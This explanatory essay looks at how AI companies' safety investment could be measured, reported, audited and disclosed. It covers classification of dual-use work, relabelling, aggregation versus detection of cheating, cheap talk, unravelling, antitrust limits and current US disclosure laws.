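### What counts as safety investment

Much of the work in an AI company serves both safety and capability. Training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it less likely to do harm and easier to sell. Anthropic had to deal with this overlap in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a September 2026 post that reported how the company divides its computing power. In a sample week in July, about 6 per cent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research went to safety, as Soni reported in *Anthropic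 says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. For research carried out by AI itself, the share was 12 per cent. Anthropic called these figures conservative because it classed work as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally.

A different rule for mixed work can reverse a ranking. Suppose two firms divide their research budgets as follows.

| | Work for safety only | Work that serves both | Figure without mixed work | Figure with mixed work |
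|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Firm A** | 4% | 10% | 4% | 14% |
| **Firm B** | 6% | 2% | 6% | 8% |

Including mixed work in the figure makes A look more careful than B, and excluding it reverses the order. The average of A's lower figure and B's higher one would be 6 per cent, which has no clear meaning.

The most detailed proposals for AI companies would exclude work that improves both safety and capability from safety figures. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies report how much computing power they use for serving customers, checking for misuse, capability research and other research, and how much sits idle. They count anything that improves capability as capability research, even if it also improves safety. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would rather misclassify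 harmless work as capability research than let capability research pass as something else. They want a definition that still works when companies redescribe their activities to get around it.

Both proposals aim to slow AI development by limiting capability research, and for that purpose it is safer to count too much work as capability research than too little. But in a report meant to correct firms' beliefs about one another's safety investment, a safety figure that is too low can persuade firms near the tipping point to stop investing in safety. The report could avoid this by listing mixed work separately.

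Computing power is also an incomplete measure of effort. Westover and Sheffield treat activities that need little of it as negligible, which makes sense if the aim is to slow AI research. But a safety team that spends $50 million on salaries and $5 million on computing power would barely appear in a report that covered only computing power, so a safety figure would need to include staff and money too.

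Readers also need to know what the figure is a percentage of. Anthropic's 6 per cent is a share of research computing, not of all computing. If research took two-thirds of all computing, safety research would take 4 per cent of the total. A company that reported 6 per cent would then seem to devote 50 per cent more computing to safety than an identical company that reported 4 per cent.

### How relabelling inflates the figure

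Suppose a firm spends $1 billion on research, including $60 million on safety. It then reclassifies $40 million of ordinary product testing as safety work. Its reported safety share rises from 6 to 10 per cent, although its technology is no safer.

If safety investments are strategic complements and rivals believe a published safety figure, they may respond by investing more, much as over-trust can help a group reach full contribution. But relabeling existing work as safety costs a rival much less if it only wants to look good. Once firms suspect one another of doing this, they will discount honest figures as well. Dean and Larsen warn that companies can misclassify work without explicit deception, because everyone involved knows which category looks better.

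One proposed safeguard is to publish short descriptions of perhaps 30 projects that the company has not classed as capability research, chosen at random in proportion to the computing power they use. If a tenth of the computing power used by such projects really went to capability research, a sample of 30 would include at least one mislabelled project 96 per cent of the time. If only a fiftieth did, the chance would be 45 per cent. These calculations assume that readers can recognise a mislabelled project from its description, which may be difficult because the company would presumably word it carefully.

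### Who made the cut?

Suppose the firms in an industry are equally large and each spends 10 per cent of its budget on safety. The next year's report puts the average at 8 per cent. With two firms, one that still spends 10 per cent knows that its rival spends 6, because the two figures must add up to 16. With four, it can't tell what each rival spends, because several combinations produce the same average.

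| What the four firms spend | Average |
|---|---|
| 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 10% |
| 10%, 10%, 10%, 2% | 8% |
| 10%, 10%, 6%, 6% | 8% |
| 8%, 8%, 8%, 8% | 8% |

A firm that has stayed at 10 per cent knows that its three rivals have cut 8 percentage points between them, but not whether one rival abandoned safety almost entirely or two made smaller cuts. Publishing a total instead of an average makes no difference if everyone knows the number of firms. Three of the firms could work out the fourth's figure by sharing their own, but they would have to trust one another to report truthfully.

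Cooperation is harder to sustain when nobody can tell who broke it. The standard account is Green and Porter's *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984), which models a cartel whose members see the market price but not one another's output. A low price may be due to a member secretly producing too much or just to weak demand. To deter cheating, the members agree that they will all stop restricting output for a fixed period whenever the price falls below a certain level. Nobody cheats in this equilibrium, but weak demand still sometimes sets off price wars, which the members have to carry out because cheating would otherwise be profitable.

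Safety investment could follow the same logic. Four firms might face payoffs like those in the earlier prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 3 a year if all invest, 4 if it alone secretly cuts, and 1 if all cut, and each values next year's payoff at 80 per cent of this year's. Because the published average contains errors, it falls below an agreed trigger in 10 per cent of years even when everyone invests, and in 40 per cent of years when one firm cuts. After a reading below the trigger, all four firms stop investing for some years.

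With these numbers, the punishment must last at least four years to make secret cuts unprofitable. On average, the firms would invest for ten years, stop for four because of an error, and then start again. Each firm's payoffs would be worth 13.1 in total, compared with 15 if the report always identified cheating correctly and 5 if nobody ever invested. If a single firm's cut raised the chance of a low reading only to 20 per cent, even a permanent punishment would not deter it. Deterrence is more likely to fail in this way when there are many firms, because one firm's cut then has little effect on the average.

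A list of the firms' figures without names would show more than an average. If rivals saw 10, 10, 10 and 2, they would know that one firm had made a large cut, but they could not direct a response at it because they would not know which firm it was. An error that affected all four figures equally would not look like cheating. The list would also show how close the highest figures are, and firms in a close race could use that to infer one another's capability.

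A report could instead state how many firms spend above a fixed minimum, such as 8 per cent. Firms would learn whether their rivals were meeting it, but little about the gap between the leaders. An independent auditor could hold the individual figures and name a firm only if it fell below the minimum. That would solve Green and Porter's problem without publishing everyone's budget, as long as the firms trusted the auditor to name the right firm.

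### Why an unaudited claim carries little information

Firms may have a reason to exaggerate their safety investment even when they would all prefer to invest together. In the earlier coordination game, a firm that cuts safety gets 2 if its rival invests and 1 if its rival cuts. So even a firm that plans to cut wants its rival to invest, and it will claim to be investing if that makes the rival more likely to invest. A firm that is investing will say the same thing, so the rival can't tell from the claim which kind of firm it faces. The game theorist Robert Aumann made this point in 1990 about a game with the same structure.

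Suppose a rival thinks that half of all firms spend heavily on safety. If every low spender also claims to spend heavily, the probability that a firm making the claim is a high spender stays at 50 per cent. If checks and penalties deter four-fifths of low spenders from making the claim, that probability rises to 83 per cent. An audit adds information by making false claims rarer, even if it does not catch them all.

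Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, writes that an auditor checking figures on computing power must establish both that the company uses the computing power the auditor can see as it claims and that it has no other computing power hidden from view. A company that uses 8 of its 100 units for safety could hide 20 units of capability research and truthfully show the auditor that 8 of the remaining 80, or 10 per cent, go to safety.

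Dean and Larsen doubt that their basic method would work against companies determined to cheat, but think that further measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent. In their example of a typical company today, research outside the capability category takes 4 per cent of computing power. If the 6 per cent error is a share of all computing power, it could be larger than the whole safety figure. Such an audit could confirm that capability research had fallen from two-thirds of computing power to a fifth, as in their example of a slowdown, but not that safety research had doubled from 4 to 8 per cent.

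Large enough penalties can make up for some of this uncertainty. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the figures through a channel that punishes misreporting, starting with the safety frameworks that California requires and moving to financial reports or stricter regulation. They expect legal liability to lead chief executives and boards to check the figures themselves, although staff could still deceive them. The maximum fine for a first violation of New York's new AI law is $1 million, which is small for a company with billions in revenue, while a false statement to investors could cost it far more.

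Outsiders have begun checking AI companies, but mostly their claims about risk. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined part of an Anthropic risk report from February 2026. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, did not object to how Anthropic presented its evidence, but recommended a larger sample and more answer options in the company's internal surveys of how staff use its models. Anthropic also plans to have its embedded evaluators monitor figures such as how it divides its computing power.

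### When silence looks like bad news

A firm may voluntarily publish a figure that an auditor can confirm, because readers may suspect a silent firm of hiding something. Suppose four firms spend 10, 8, 5 and 2 per cent on safety. Customers favour safer firms and assume that a silent firm spends the average of all silent firms. If no firm publishes, customers assume each one spends 6.25 per cent.

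The firms at 10 and 8 per cent look better if they publish, so they do. Customers then estimate 3.5 per cent for each of the two silent firms, so the firm at 5 per cent publishes too. Only the firm at 2 per cent remains silent, and customers can infer that its figure is the lowest. Economists call this unravelling, and Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom set out the logic in separate papers in 1981.

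Unravelling can stop early, or never start, if publishing a safety figure harms a firm, for instance by revealing its capability or plans to rivals. Suppose the harm is equivalent to looking 2 percentage points less safe. The firms at 10 and 8 per cent still publish, but the firm at 5 per cent would gain only 1.5 points by publishing, so it stays silent. If the harm is equivalent to 4 points, even the firm at 10 per cent gains too little, and nobody publishes.

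Silence is also ambiguous if a firm may never have measured its safety investment. A common definition of that investment would make this a less convincing excuse for not publishing. Until one exists, the published figures may give a misleading picture of the industry. If only the firms at 10 and 8 per cent report, the published average is 9 per cent, although the true average is 6.25 per cent.

People already compare AI companies by how much they reveal. In November 2026, OpenAI published measurements of how well its models predict text at the end of pretraining, an indicator of capability. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that publication gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thanked OpenAI and added, "More than Anthropic did!" Such remarks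 put pressure on silent companies, but OpenAI's figures don't show how much it invests in safety.

### Disclosure can change what a firm wants to know

Requiring a firm to publish what it discovers about its own risks may lead it to investigate them more, or to investigate them less. Sengupta (2017), in *Information Acquisition and Disclosure of Environmental Risk*, models two firms that sell the same product and do not know how likely their own production is to cause environmental damage. Each can pay a fixed cost to find out before choosing how much to produce and how much to spend on prevention. A firm that causes damage must pay compensation for part or all of it.

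Mandatory disclosure makes each firm willing to pay more for the investigation. A firm that discovers a low risk expects to pay little compensation, so it produces more. A rival that sees this result produces less, which makes the good news more valuable. Bad news is also worse when the rival sees it, but a firm with bad news produces less and so has less to lose. If the liability rate, the damage per unit and the highest possible risk are all set to 1, Sengupta's formulas imply that a firm will pay up to 0.079 to learn its risk under mandatory disclosure, about a quarter more than the 0.063 it will pay without it.

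Sengupta also concludes that mandatory disclosure increases expected damage because it raises a firm's average output. But the paper's formulas give the same average output whether or not the results are public, and a firm that discovers a high risk cuts its output more when its rival knows. Expected damage should therefore be lower with disclosure.

The model leaves out customers and regulators who punish a firm for bad results. Suppose a test costs a firm 1 and has a 30 per cent chance of finding a serious flaw, and that fixing the flaw saves the firm 10. If the result stays private, the firm gains 2 on average by testing. But if it has to publish the flaw and loses 15 in sales, it loses 2.5 on average by testing, so it is better off not running the test.

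If published figures count only the flaws a firm finds, the firm can look safer by testing less. A regulator can avoid this by requiring the tests. It could also publish how much each firm spends on testing, whatever the tests find, so that if a firm stopped looking for flaws, its published spending would fall.

### When competitors may share figures

Competition law deals mainly with agreements. A company that publishes its own safety budget, voluntarily or because a law requires it, is not making an agreement with its rivals. The legal risk grows if companies arrange to exchange figures or use them to coordinate prices, output or release dates. American courts usually weigh an exchange's benefits against its harm to competition, and are more suspicious if the industry has few firms and the data are recent, detailed and linked to named companies. A safety budget is less sensitive than a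 price, but it can reveal a company's costs and plans.

In 1996, the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said they would normally not challenge a survey of health care prices or wages that met several conditions. A third party had to run it, and data that competitors could see had to be more than three months old. Each statistic had to combine figures from at least five providers, none of which could account for more than a quarter of it. The agencies withdrew this guidance in 2023, so meeting its conditions no longer brings the same assurance.

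A report on four AI companies would have failed the test. A report on five could also have failed if it gave their total computing power and one company owned more than a quarter of it. The old conditions also conflict with what cooperation requires. Publishing only older, aggregated data makes it harder for firms to collude on prices, but it also makes it harder to discover which firm cut its safety budget, and the delay gives that firm longer to profit from the cut. Lawful publication doesn't guarantee a good result either. The Danish competition authority itself published the concrete prices that helped producers keep prices high.

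Published safety figures could also become evidence of an agreement if companies used them to enforce a common pace. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

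Most of the antitrust experts consulted by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, for its November 2026 publication *AI & Antitrust* opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could say who may collect safety figures, how old and how aggregated the figures must be, and what companies may discuss after seeing them. A law requiring every company to publish the same figures would remove the need for an agreement to share them, but any later agreement to slow down would still raise an antitrust question.

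### What AI companies have to disclose now

California's SB 53 is the most important American disclosure law already in force. The text in AGORA's database of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), does not require developers to publish their safety spending, staff numbers or division of computing power. The law uses computing power only to determine which models it covers. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summaries of the risk assessments they carry out under it. Each developer writes its own framework, so a developer that plans fewer assessments may have less to disclose.

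The law contains some provisions that a safety figure would need. It bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. Developers may remove trade secrets from published documents, but must generally describe and justify what they removed and keep the full version for five years. From January 2027, the state will also publish an annual report that combines information on serious safety incidents without naming companies. Firms could learn more from this report about how dangerous the technology is, but not what their rivals spend.

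New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed its final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Large developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. They must also file a statement that includes identifying information with the state's financial regulator (Cybersecurity Law Report, *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*). None of these duties requires developers to disclose how much they invest in safety.

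Under other arrangements, auditors could check such figures if companies had to produce them. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster, but the audits do not start until 2028. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Reuters reported that minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. The reported commitments do not include publishing budgets.

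Independent raters can ask companies for information but cannot require it. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades companies on their policies and practices. A grade may help customers compare companies, but a rival cannot tell from it how much a company spends on safety, or whether a lower grade reflects a smaller budget or a weaker policy.

Financial filings carry stronger legal liability, but Anthropic's have revealed little about safety investment. Its draft prospectus did not disclose how much it had spent on safety research, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Anthropic did acknowledge in the draft that safety research competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled staff. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the public filing of October 2026 played down the company's willingness to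 make real sacrifices for safety.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates from the October filing that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, including at least $5.93 billion on training, research and internal use. The breakdown has no separate line for safety. If all of the $5.93 billion had gone to research, and safety had received 6 per cent of it throughout, safety's share would have been about $360 million. But the 6 per cent figure comes from a single week in July, after the period ended, and the $5.93 billion includes internal uses that may not count as research. A rival estimating Anthropic's safety budget from these figures could easily be wrong by a large amount, and would still have to guess what the company spends on safety staff.
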